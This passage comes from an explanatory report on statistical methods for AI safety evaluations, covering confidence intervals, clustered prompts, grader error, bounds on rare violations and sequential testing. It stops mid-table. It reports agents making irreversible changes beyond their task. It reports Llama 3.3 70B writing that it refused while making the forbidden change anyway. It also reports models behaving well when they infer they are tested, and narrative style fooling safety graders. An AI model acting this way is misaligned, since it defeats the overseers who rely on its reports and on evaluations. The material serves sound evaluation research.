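*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the full report behind the NIST summary. It shows that the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions, but needlessly wide intervals for performance on the fixed questions.

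They also show how to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version for violations would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = model effect + prompt effect

where p is the chance that a particular model violates on a particular prompt. The analysis estimates a separate effect for each model and treats the prompt effects as draws from a bell-shaped distribution. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, this gave narrower intervals than simple averages.

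A mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. In an example from NIST, several AI models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of puzzles, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. Their repeated answers to the same question were more consistent on the table puzzles, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator could therefore gain more by adding questions to the table set and by collecting more answers per question on the fallacy set.

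The extra precision depends on extra assumptions that may suit safety tests less well. If most prompts never produce a violation, it is hard to tell from the data whether such a prompt's chance of producing one is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so the result depends partly on the assumed bell shape.

### Groups of related prompts

Test authors often write many versions of one harmful request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Miller's remedy is to add up the deviations from the average difference d̄ within each group before squaring them:

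standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (d − d̄))²)

Adjusting for groups increases the standard error when deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, because they add up, but changes it little when they are unrelated and mostly cancel. On a benchmark that asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, the adjustment nearly doubled the standard error of a model's score. Safety tests that translate each request into several languages have the same structure.

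For planning, a simpler formula is useful. With m prompts per group and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the developer's 1,000 prompts were 50 requests, each phrased 20 ways, and 20 prompts led both models to commit violations. If the differences between the two models' results have a correlation of even 0.1 across phrasings of the same request, the design effect is 2.9. The standard error then rises from 0.94 to 1.6 points, and the P value rises from 0.0015 to about 0.06.

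Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary when school maths problems share templates. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all came from just ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

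Adjusting for groups doesn't fully correct a test that has only a few groups. Resampling whole templates raised the 51 percent to 85 percent. On a set of programming tasks, the same technique succeeded 53 percent of the time when the tasks came from two software projects and never when they came from one, because a single project provides no information about differences between projects. Qiu had more success by estimating ρ from separate pilot data or from other systems' earlier results and widening the intervals to match. The typical ρ was about 0.74 for the maths templates and 0.04 for the software projects, so a value from one kind of test is a poor estimate for another.

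### Several answers to each prompt

A model may violate on one attempt at a prompt and refuse on the next. The table breaks down Larsen's results by model and temperature, giving the percentage of harmful prompts whose label (refusal, partial help or compliance) changed across the five sampling seeds:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
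| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Across the 20 combinations of seed and temperature, the answer's label changed for 18 to 28 percent of prompts, depending on the model, and for 24.9 percent on average. Many of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average fell to 11.4 percent. The changes were concentrated in borderline requests. For 89 percent of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable.

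For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer to a prompt matched the majority label of its 20 answers on 92.5 percent of prompts. Larsen concludes that testing with one answer per prompt is unreliable. It is unreliable for judging individual prompts, but much less so for estimating a violation rate averaged over many prompts. One answer to each of 1,000 prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the one-attempt rate, and the ordinary standard error already includes the noise from sampling answers. Taking a majority vote for each prompt can hide violations. A prompt that produces violations in 8 of 20 answers would count as safe, although its violation rate is 40 percent.

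Additional answers to each prompt make the estimate more precise. The evaluator should average the answers to each prompt and apply the paired formula to the averages. Treating ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts as 10,000 independent results would make the standard error too small. In one of Miller's examples, asking for ten answers instead of one to each of a test's 198 questions reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

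Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the noise with less computation, but it also changes the model's behaviour. Suppose one random choice decides whether a model commits a violation, with a 40 percent chance of a violation on every prompt. At temperature zero the model always takes the more likely option, so a test would find no violations. Miller advises against changing the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting.

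### Small counts

The usual 95 percent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this approximation fails in small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time.

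They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The approximation works worst near zero, where violation rates in safety tests tend to be, so this choice makes it look more accurate than it would be in those tests. If the true violation rate is 1 percent, 37 percent of tests with 100 prompts will find no violations. The formula then gives an interval from 0 to 0, so its intervals can contain the true rate in at most 63 percent of such tests.

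For one violation in 50 prompts, four methods give these 95 percent intervals:

| Method | Interval for the violation rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −1.9 to 5.9 percent |
| Wilson | 0.4 to 10.5 percent |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.05 to 10.6 percent |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.5 to 10.4 percent |

The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, which guarantees at least 95 percent coverage but often makes the interval wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

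The choice of interval also matters when comparing two models. Suppose that in a category of 50 prompts, four caused violations only in the old model and none only in the new one. The ordinary paired interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 15.6 points, which excludes zero. A method by Bonett and Price adds one prompt to each of those two counts and gives an interval from −1.3 to 16.7 points, which includes zero. McNemar's mid-p test gives a P value of 0.06, which is also not significant at the 5% level. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than a paired Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues. Bootstrap intervals for paired yes-or-no results were too narrow even with 100 items.

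### Many categories

Safety reports often divide their results into categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. If a developer tests 20 categories separately at the 0.05 level and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The chance of at least one apparent improvement is about 40 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for 20 categories. The Šidák correction gives almost the same threshold, 1 − 0.95^(1/20). Both are stricter than necessary when the tests are closely related, as they are when several new methods are compared with the same baseline on the same prompts. The Romano–Wolf procedure accounts for these relationships by resampling the data to estimate how large the largest difference tends to be by chance. Arawjo recommends it for tests with at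 least 30 items.

The developer's 1,000 prompts would give 20 categories of 50, with an average of 4 violations per category for the old model and 2.5 for the new one. As the example with 50 prompts shows, even a fall from four violations to none would not be significant in a single category. It makes more sense to name the overall rate as the main outcome in advance and use the categories to decide what to test next. A strict correction is a good reason not to announce an improvement in a category. But if violations rose in a category, it is worth testing more prompts of that kind even when the rise is not significant after the correction, because it may be a new danger.

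Choosing among many variants on a small test is also risky. Arawjo compared eight system prompts on random sets of 20 items, and 43 percent of the time the highest-scoring prompt was not truly the best.

### How many prompts a test needs

For 80 percent power at the 0.05 level, with one answer per prompt and unrelated results for the two models, Miller's formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

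where p₁ and p₂ are the true violation rates and n is the number of independent prompts per model. Detecting a fall from 8 to 5 percent takes about 1,060 prompts, so the developer's test was nearly large enough. Detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 4,670. A test with 1,000 prompts would expect 10 violations against 5 and would detect the difference only about one time in four.

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the new model violated only on prompts where the old one also did, about 1,560 would be enough. Related prompts increase the number needed, and a design effect of 2.9 would raise it from 4,670 to about 13,500. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, but that figure comes from an example with a difference of 3 percentage points, and the violation rate can't fall that far if the old model violates on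 only 1 percent of prompts.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. But Larsen's two graders both labelled 35,005 of the answers, and one classed 5.6 percent of them as compliance while the other classed 8.3 percent. That gap is almost as large as the improvement the developer announced.

Two numbers describe a grader that gives yes-or-no labels. Its sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The observed rate is then

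observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for a model's failure rate.

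Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and a new method reduces the true violation rate from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. The observed rate falls only from 1.45 to 1.09 percent, a reduction of about one quarter instead of four fifths, because most of the flagged answers are harmless. The grader's errors also reduce the test's power, so detecting this improvement would take about 15,500 prompts per model, compared with about 2,900 with a perfect grader.

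If the grader has the same error rates on both models, it multiplies the true difference in violation rates by its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, here 0.89, so it can't create a difference where there is none. A grader whose error rates differ between the models is a more serious danger.

### A change of style that looks like safety

Safety training often changes how a model writes as well as what it is willing to say. It may add warnings, change the tone or make answers longer. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) and similar studies find that such features can influence graders. That paper tested five superficial features that don't affect how safe an answer is, three of them specific to safety evaluation.

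*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how an answer's style affects its grading. The researchers took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, the grader from the HarmBench benchmark missed 36 percent of harmful answers, up from 12 percent, and flagged 14 percent of harmless ones, down from 22 percent.

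Now suppose that an old and a new model both violate on 8 percent of prompts, and that the new one has merely learned to answer in a narrative style. With those error rates, the HarmBench grader would report 27.3 percent for the old model and 18.0 percent for the new one. The new method would seem to have prevented a third of all violations without preventing any. With LLaMA Guard, a grader whose false-positive rate rose from 12 to 18 percent on the stories, the same change of style would look like an increase from 18.7 to 24.4 percent. (Each error rate comes from only 50 answers, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.)

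Graders can also be less consistent on one model than on another. Larsen found that a grader gave different labels to identical answers in 0.44 percent of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61 percent of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Checking the grader against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders validated on one model's answers perform worse on other models and defences, and that many perform close to random guessing on some models. An evaluator therefore needs human labels for answers from both models.

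Correcting two models' scores with one shared set of grader error rates can be worse than not correcting them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but one grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that clearly excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the formula gave an interval more than 100 points wide, because the grader was barely better than chance on one model's answers. On maths questions, where the grader's error rates did not differ significantly between the models, the shared correction still produced a false difference of 8.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model, with confidence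 intervals, and making a weaker claim when the rates are poor or differ.

Even a grader that agrees closely with people can produce a significant difference that human scores don't show. In one example, Arawjo averaged six language models' grades for 860 student essays on four topics. The averaged grades had what researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement" with human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). A test on these raw grades found a highly significant difference between topics (P = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (P = 0.47). The language models had overrated one topic and underrated another.

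Arawjo's software package, evalstats, corrects for this with prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, for a comparison of two models,

corrected difference = grader's difference on all prompts + average of (human difference − grader's difference) on the labelled prompts

Suppose the developer's grader shows an improvement of 3 points on all 1,000 prompts. People then label both models' answers to 200 of the prompts. On those 200, the grader shows an improvement of 3.5 points, but the human labels show only 1. The grader overstated the improvement by 2.5 points, so the corrected improvement is 3 − 2.5, or 0.5 points. A refined version of this correction gives the grader's scores less weight when they predict the human labels badly. For the essays, with 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (P = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the test with 300 random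 choices of essays to label, and it gave a false alarm 5 percent of the time, as it should.

The method works only if the evaluator randomly chooses the prompts for labelling. A paired comparison needs labels for both models' answers to each chosen prompt. Nobody should use the same labels to improve the grader's instructions, because the grader would then look more accurate on the labelled answers than it is on the rest. Labellers should not know which model wrote each answer.

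The confidence interval must also include uncertainty about the grader's error rates. If the grader errs independently on 5 percent of each model's answers, the correction estimated from 200 labelled prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, twice the 1.10 points in the original comparison. An evaluator who uses the Rogan–Gladen formula can include this uncertainty by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, did this 10,000 times. Each time, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) from their estimated distributions, and applied the formula again. The middle 95 percent of the results formed the interval. For a safety comparison, the evaluator would resample groups of related prompts and draw separate error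 rates for each model.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which is too few when violations are rare. On 30 random prompts from the developer's test, the old model would produce two or three violations and the new model one or two. It would be more efficient for people to read all 130 flagged answers and a random sample of the other 1,870. Reading the flagged answers would remove the false positives from both models' counts, and the sample could be used to estimate how many violations the grader missed. The analysis must then weight each label by the inverse of the answer's chance of selection, because flagged answers are heavily overrepresented.

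## What few or no observed violations show

A test of ordinary size may find no violations in a very safe model. Suppose the developer's next checkpoint answers 520 harmful prompts with no violations. Its violation rate could still be above zero, because a checkpoint that violates once in 1,000 answers would show no violations on such a test 59 percent of the time. But the result rules out high rates, which is what a bound claim requires.

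### The upper bound

If each output has a chance p of being a violation, and the outputs are independent, the chance of no violations in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent trials produce no violations, the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the violation rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher rate, a test with no violations would happen less than 5 percent of the time. For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Medical researchers have used this "rule of three" since the 1980s for side effects that nobody has yet observed.

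For 520 clean outputs, the exact bound is 0.57 percent and the approximation gives 0.58. With one violation, the equation also has to include the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The bound is then about 4.7/n, and with two violations it is about 6.3/n.

| Independent trials | No violations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 65.7% | 81.1% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
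| 520 | 0.57% | 0.91% | 1.2% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.23% | 0.30% |

A test that finds one violation can still show that the violation rate is below a given bound, but it needs more outputs. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 outputs with no violations, 473 with one, or 628 with two.

The bound also has to be higher if it covers several kinds of violation at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version for M categories, ln(M/0.05)/n. With 20 categories this is about 6/n, twice the bound for one. M has to include the categories that appeared as well as those that didn't. Counting only the categories that never appeared would make M depend on the data, and the resulting bound would fail too often.

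### Five safe training runs

The same formula works for a method if n counts training runs and p is the share of runs that produce an unsafe checkpoint. Five runs, all safe, are consistent with a method that produces an unsafe checkpoint in up to 45 percent of runs. The rule of three would give 60 percent because it is inaccurate for such a small n. It takes 59 runs, all safe, to get the bound below 5 percent.

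Pooling the outputs from several runs hides this problem. Suppose one in five runs of a method produces a checkpoint that violates on 10 percent of prompts, while the others never violate. The method's average rate is then 2 percent. A developer who trains five models and tests each on 520 prompts has a 33 percent chance of getting no bad run, and so no violations in 2,600 outputs. The formula would then give a bound of 0.12 percent, which is reasonable for the five checkpoints but far below the method's average rate.

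### How far a clean result shifts the odds

An upper bound doesn't tell readers how much a clean test should change their opinion of a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio. Suppose the violation rate is either an elevated value p_u or a lower, acceptable value p_s. The ratio compares the chance of a clean test under the two:

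Λ = ((1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s))^n

A reader who starts with some odds that the rate is elevated should multiply them by Λ. For 520 prompts and an acceptable rate of half the elevated one, the results are:

| Elevated rate | Chance of a clean test at that rate | Chance at half that rate | Λ | A 50 percent belief in the elevated rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
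| 0.01% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

The clean test is strong evidence in the first row and almost no evidence in the last. For small rates, ln Λ is approximately −n(p_u − p_s), so the shift depends on how many more violations are expected at the elevated rate than at the acceptable one. The difference is 2.6 violations in the first row and only 0.026 in the last. If the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, the gap shrinks as both get smaller. Choosing a much lower acceptable rate helps only a little. Even with an acceptable rate of zero, Λ would be 0.59 for an elevated rate of 0.1 percent.

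Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean outputs when the elevated rate is 1 percent, 4,602 when it is 0.1 percent and 46,049 when it is 0.01 percent. Kaur assumes that the largest feasible benchmark has 100,000 independent prompts. With that many, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. A benchmark ten times larger would lower that threshold only tenfold, to about 1 in 720,000.

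One violation in 520 outputs still favours a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent almost sevenfold, because a 1 percent rate would produce about five on average. Between rates of 0.05 and 0.1 percent, one violation favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, and the factor approaches 2 for much rarer violations. So when violations are very rare, finding one is much more informative than finding none.

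Kaur also compared the power of eight widely used test suites to detect a drop in the violation rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Power ranged from 14.9 percent for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3 percent for one of 2,100. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful prompts, had a power of 22.6 percent.

Kaur assumed the 1 percent rate for every suite, so these figures reflect only the number of prompts, not any other aspect of a suite's quality. The smallest suite, XSTest, and the largest, SafetyBench, don't measure harmful answers. XSTest measures over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

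Bounding one model's violation rate takes fewer prompts than detecting that the rate has halved. If no violations are observed, 299 prompts are enough to bound the rate at 1 percent, and seven of the eight suites have that many. None has the 2,995 needed to bound it at 0.1 percent.

A better attack can provide more evidence about safety than a larger benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's attack campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a violation to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models violate on 0.1 percent of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05 percent. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the success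 rate against unsafe models, evaluators need to run the campaign on models known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result.

### When the trials are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials. If the 520 prompts are 52 requests phrased ten ways each, and the phrasing never changes the outcome, the test has only 52 independent trials and the bound is 5.6 percent instead of 0.57 percent. If the outcomes for different phrasings of a request have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the bound is roughly 1.1 percent. Kaur recommends modeling the correlation directly, such as with a beta-binomial distribution, because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

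When evaluators sample several answers per prompt, the number of prompts with harmful answers doesn't show how often the model's answers are harmful. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five answers per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers can therefore calculate an interval for the share of prompts (0.3 to 3.1 percent), but not for the share of answers.

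An attack campaign in which each prompt depends on the previous answers counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. Trials can also be dependent if a model behaves well whenever it infers that someone is testing it, because thousands of clean answers may then all result from that inference. Five post-training runs from one base model are not independent runs of the whole method, because they share their pretraining.

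The upper bound on the violation rate also depends on how many violations the grader catches. If it catches only 80 percent, finding none in 520 outputs gives a bound of 0.72 percent, rather than the 0.57 percent a perfect grader would give.

### One audit of an agent

Agents that can change a company's records may do lasting damage in one run and none in the next. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 office tasks in a simulated business system and repeated each task 8 to 32 times. After each run, software compared the database with its original state and recorded any irreversible change outside the scope of the task. In one task, the agent had to wait for a review board's approval before making a change.

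Among the four models used to develop the test, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these combinations would have missed the damage 80 percent of the time. For three models that Khurdi had held out, the figure was 57.5 percent, but it came from only five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight set in advance, so Khurdi doesn't treat it as confirmation.

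No combination caused damage in every run, and the highest count was 12 out of 16. If the damaging combinations had caused damage every time, one run of each would have found them all. However, only five damaging combinations came from the held-out models, so combinations that cause damage every time could still make up as much as 45 percent of all damaging combinations, by the same calculation as for five safe training runs.

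The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, an auditor needs about 18 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing damage at least once. But the true rate could be as low as 5.3 percent, and then the auditor would need about 55 runs.

The 80 percent figure is not an estimate for agents in general, because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, and the average includes only combinations where damage occurred. The figure also applies to each task separately. The smallest model caused damage on seven tasks, and if a single run of each task missed the damage 80 percent of the time, running all seven once would miss all of it only about 21 percent of the time.

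A record that shows no violations can be wrong. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it was refusing but made the forbidden change anyway. A grader that read only the transcript would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals.

### Testing until the result pleases

The upper bound is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance. If a checkpoint violates on 1 percent of prompts, a test with 299 new prompts will find no violations about 5 percent of the time. A developer who repeats the test up to ten times, stopping at the first clean result, has a 40 percent chance of getting one to publish. Checking continuously is worse, because anyone who recalculates an ordinary P value after every observation will eventually get a significant result, even when there is no effect (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with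 anytime-valid guarantees*).

Yet an auditor who has already seen serious damage shouldn't have to complete another 50 runs, and one who sees a promising result may want to collect more data. Anytime-valid methods allow auditors to stop early or continue. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains these methods as bets against the hypothesis under test, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

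For example, take the hypothesis that the violation rate is 1 percent or more, and bet that it is really 0.1 percent. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. Each output multiplies it by the ratio of its probabilities under the two rates:

- a safe output multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009;
- a violation multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

If the true rate is 1 percent or more, the bettor's money doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the total after every output and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1 percent. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. This one is a version of the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald published in 1945.

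With no violations, the total reaches 20 after 332 outputs, while the fixed test needs 299. With one violation, it reaches 20 after 587 outputs, while the fixed test needs 473. The sequential test takes more outputs, but the developer doesn't have to decide beforehand how many violations to allow. A method with a true violation rate of 0.1 percent fails the fixed test of 299 outputs about a quarter of the time, whereas the developer can continue the sequential test after a violation.

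Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, developed a sequential test for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. When the ability is truly absent, the test needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials and the same guarantees. They also found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

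These guarantees don't hold for every kind of retesting. A developer who loses money on a bet can't discard the result and start again with 1 unit. A repaired model is a new checkpoint and needs its own test. A developer who tests ten unsafe versions this way may have up to a 40 percent chance of passing at least one.

Developers who fix the failures they find may care more about failures they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an anytime-valid upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues tested the bound on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures into 538 kinds. With accurate labels, the bound took an average of 3,045 sessions to fall below 10 percent. It treats all failures as equally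 serious, so a very rare but catastrophic one could remain undiscovered even when the bound is low.

### Audits that search for weaknesses

Auditors often use the results so far to decide what to test next. The violation rate in such an audit doesn't directly estimate the average rate, because the auditor has looked for difficult cases. Zhou and colleagues use e-processes to test two other hypotheses. The first is that the model performs well enough on every subgroup above a certain share of inputs, such as 5 percent, and rejecting it shows that the model has a weakness. The second is that the auditor's strategy will find a weak subgroup within a set number of trials, and rejecting it means that the model has passed the audit.

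Passing an audit is good evidence that a model is generally reliable only if the auditor would have found a weakness that existed. In experiments with science questions, researchers deliberately made a model worse at chemistry. Audits that followed a plan fixed in advance often missed the fault and passed the model. Adaptive auditors found it more often, and one that knew where to look needed only about 15 to 25 answers to find it.

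### Training methods that may return no model

The tests so far take place after training. A Seldonian algorithm instead includes a safety test in the learning method and refuses to return a model that fails. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named the approach after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, where values above zero are unacceptable, and a tolerated error probability, δ. The algorithm a, given random data D, must satisfy

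Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Most versions of the algorithm split the data in two, use one part to train a candidate model, and use the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, Thomas and colleagues ran their algorithm 200 times, and it never returned a treatment policy that made low blood sugar more common.

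Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) adapted the approach to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They used people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harm. They then trained the language model to be helpful while keeping its predicted cost low, with an extra margin to make it likely to pass the safety test. The test estimates the average cost of the model's answers to held-out prompts and uses a t-test to get the upper bound.

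The guarantee covers less than the phrase "high-confidence safety" may suggest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns either no model or one whose *average* cost, as the cost model scores it, is within the limit on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. This leaves several gaps:

- Some answers can still be very harmful because, as with the usual cost limit in safe reinforcement learning, only the average counts.
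- The cost model can be wrong about what is harmful.
- The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian.
- The prompts in actual use may differ from those in the test.

The bound δ also does not limit the share of *returned* models that are unsafe. Suppose δ is 10 percent, and 90 of 100 training runs produce an unsafe candidate. The test may pass nine of these and all ten safe candidates. Then 9 percent of the runs return an unsafe model, which is within the limit, but nearly half of the 19 returned models are unsafe.

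The safety test protects against an unlucky training seed because it examines the checkpoint that the algorithm is about to return. But a developer who gets no model and keeps retraining until one passes is again testing until they get the result they want. With δ at 10 percent and new test data each time, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe candidates passes could be as high as 65 percent. If the developer reused the same test data, that limit would no longer hold, because they could gradually fit the model to the data.

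Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee in 30 training trials with δ set at 10 percent, and none returned a model that their cost model scored as unsafe. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe models is 9.5 percent, just low enough to support the guarantee of 10 percent. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model.

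## Estimating violation rates too small to count

A test without violations gives an upper bound on the violation rate, but the true rate could be just below the bound or a thousand times lower. Estimating the rate by counting, with a standard error of 10% of its value, takes about 100 violations. A developer would need about a million outputs to see that many if the rate were 1 in 10,000, and about 100 billion if it were 1 in a billion. Methods from physics, finance and engineering can sometimes estimate such rates from a few thousand outputs, but their estimates can also be badly wrong without visible sign.

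### Rare outputs and rare inputs

A violation rate of 1 in 100,000 can arise in two ways. Every prompt may have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a violation (rare outputs), or one prompt in 100,000 may produce a violation every time (rare inputs). Suppose a tester collects 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With rare outputs, the tester should expect about ten violations among the million answers. With rare inputs, the tester has a 99 percent chance of finding none, because the test includes only 1,000 different prompts.

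Most models probably have some of both. If Q(c) is the chance that an answer to prompt c is a violation, the overall violation rate is the average of Q(c) over all prompts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often rare outputs occur. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and collected one answer per request at temperature zero, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1.0.

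| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature, and some from grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would get at least one false alarm. But the same grader flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which implies a false-positive rate of at most about 1 in 50,000 on that model's answers. False alarms can explain most of the 74 percent only if the grader makes mistakes much more often on Llama's answers.

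### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates Q(c) by sampling from a different model that violates more often, then correcting for the difference:

1. The tester makes a *proposal model*, an altered version of the original that produces violations much more often.
2. The proposal model writes k answers to the prompt, and the grader sets h = 1 for each violation and h = 0 for every other answer.
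3. For each violation x, the tester calculates the probability of exactly that text under the original model, p(x), and under the proposal model, q(x). Each is the product of the model's probabilities for successive tokens, the pieces of text that it writes one at a time.
4. Each violation gets the weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the sum of the weights divided by k.

estimate of Q(c) = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

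If the proposal model makes a violating answer 1,000 times more likely than the original model does, that answer counts as a thousandth of a violation. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every violation that the original can.

In this invented example, a model refuses a request 99.99 percent of the time. Its rare harmful answers are either a list of steps or a story containing the same information. For simplicity, there is only one possible list and one possible story.

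| Answer | Original model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
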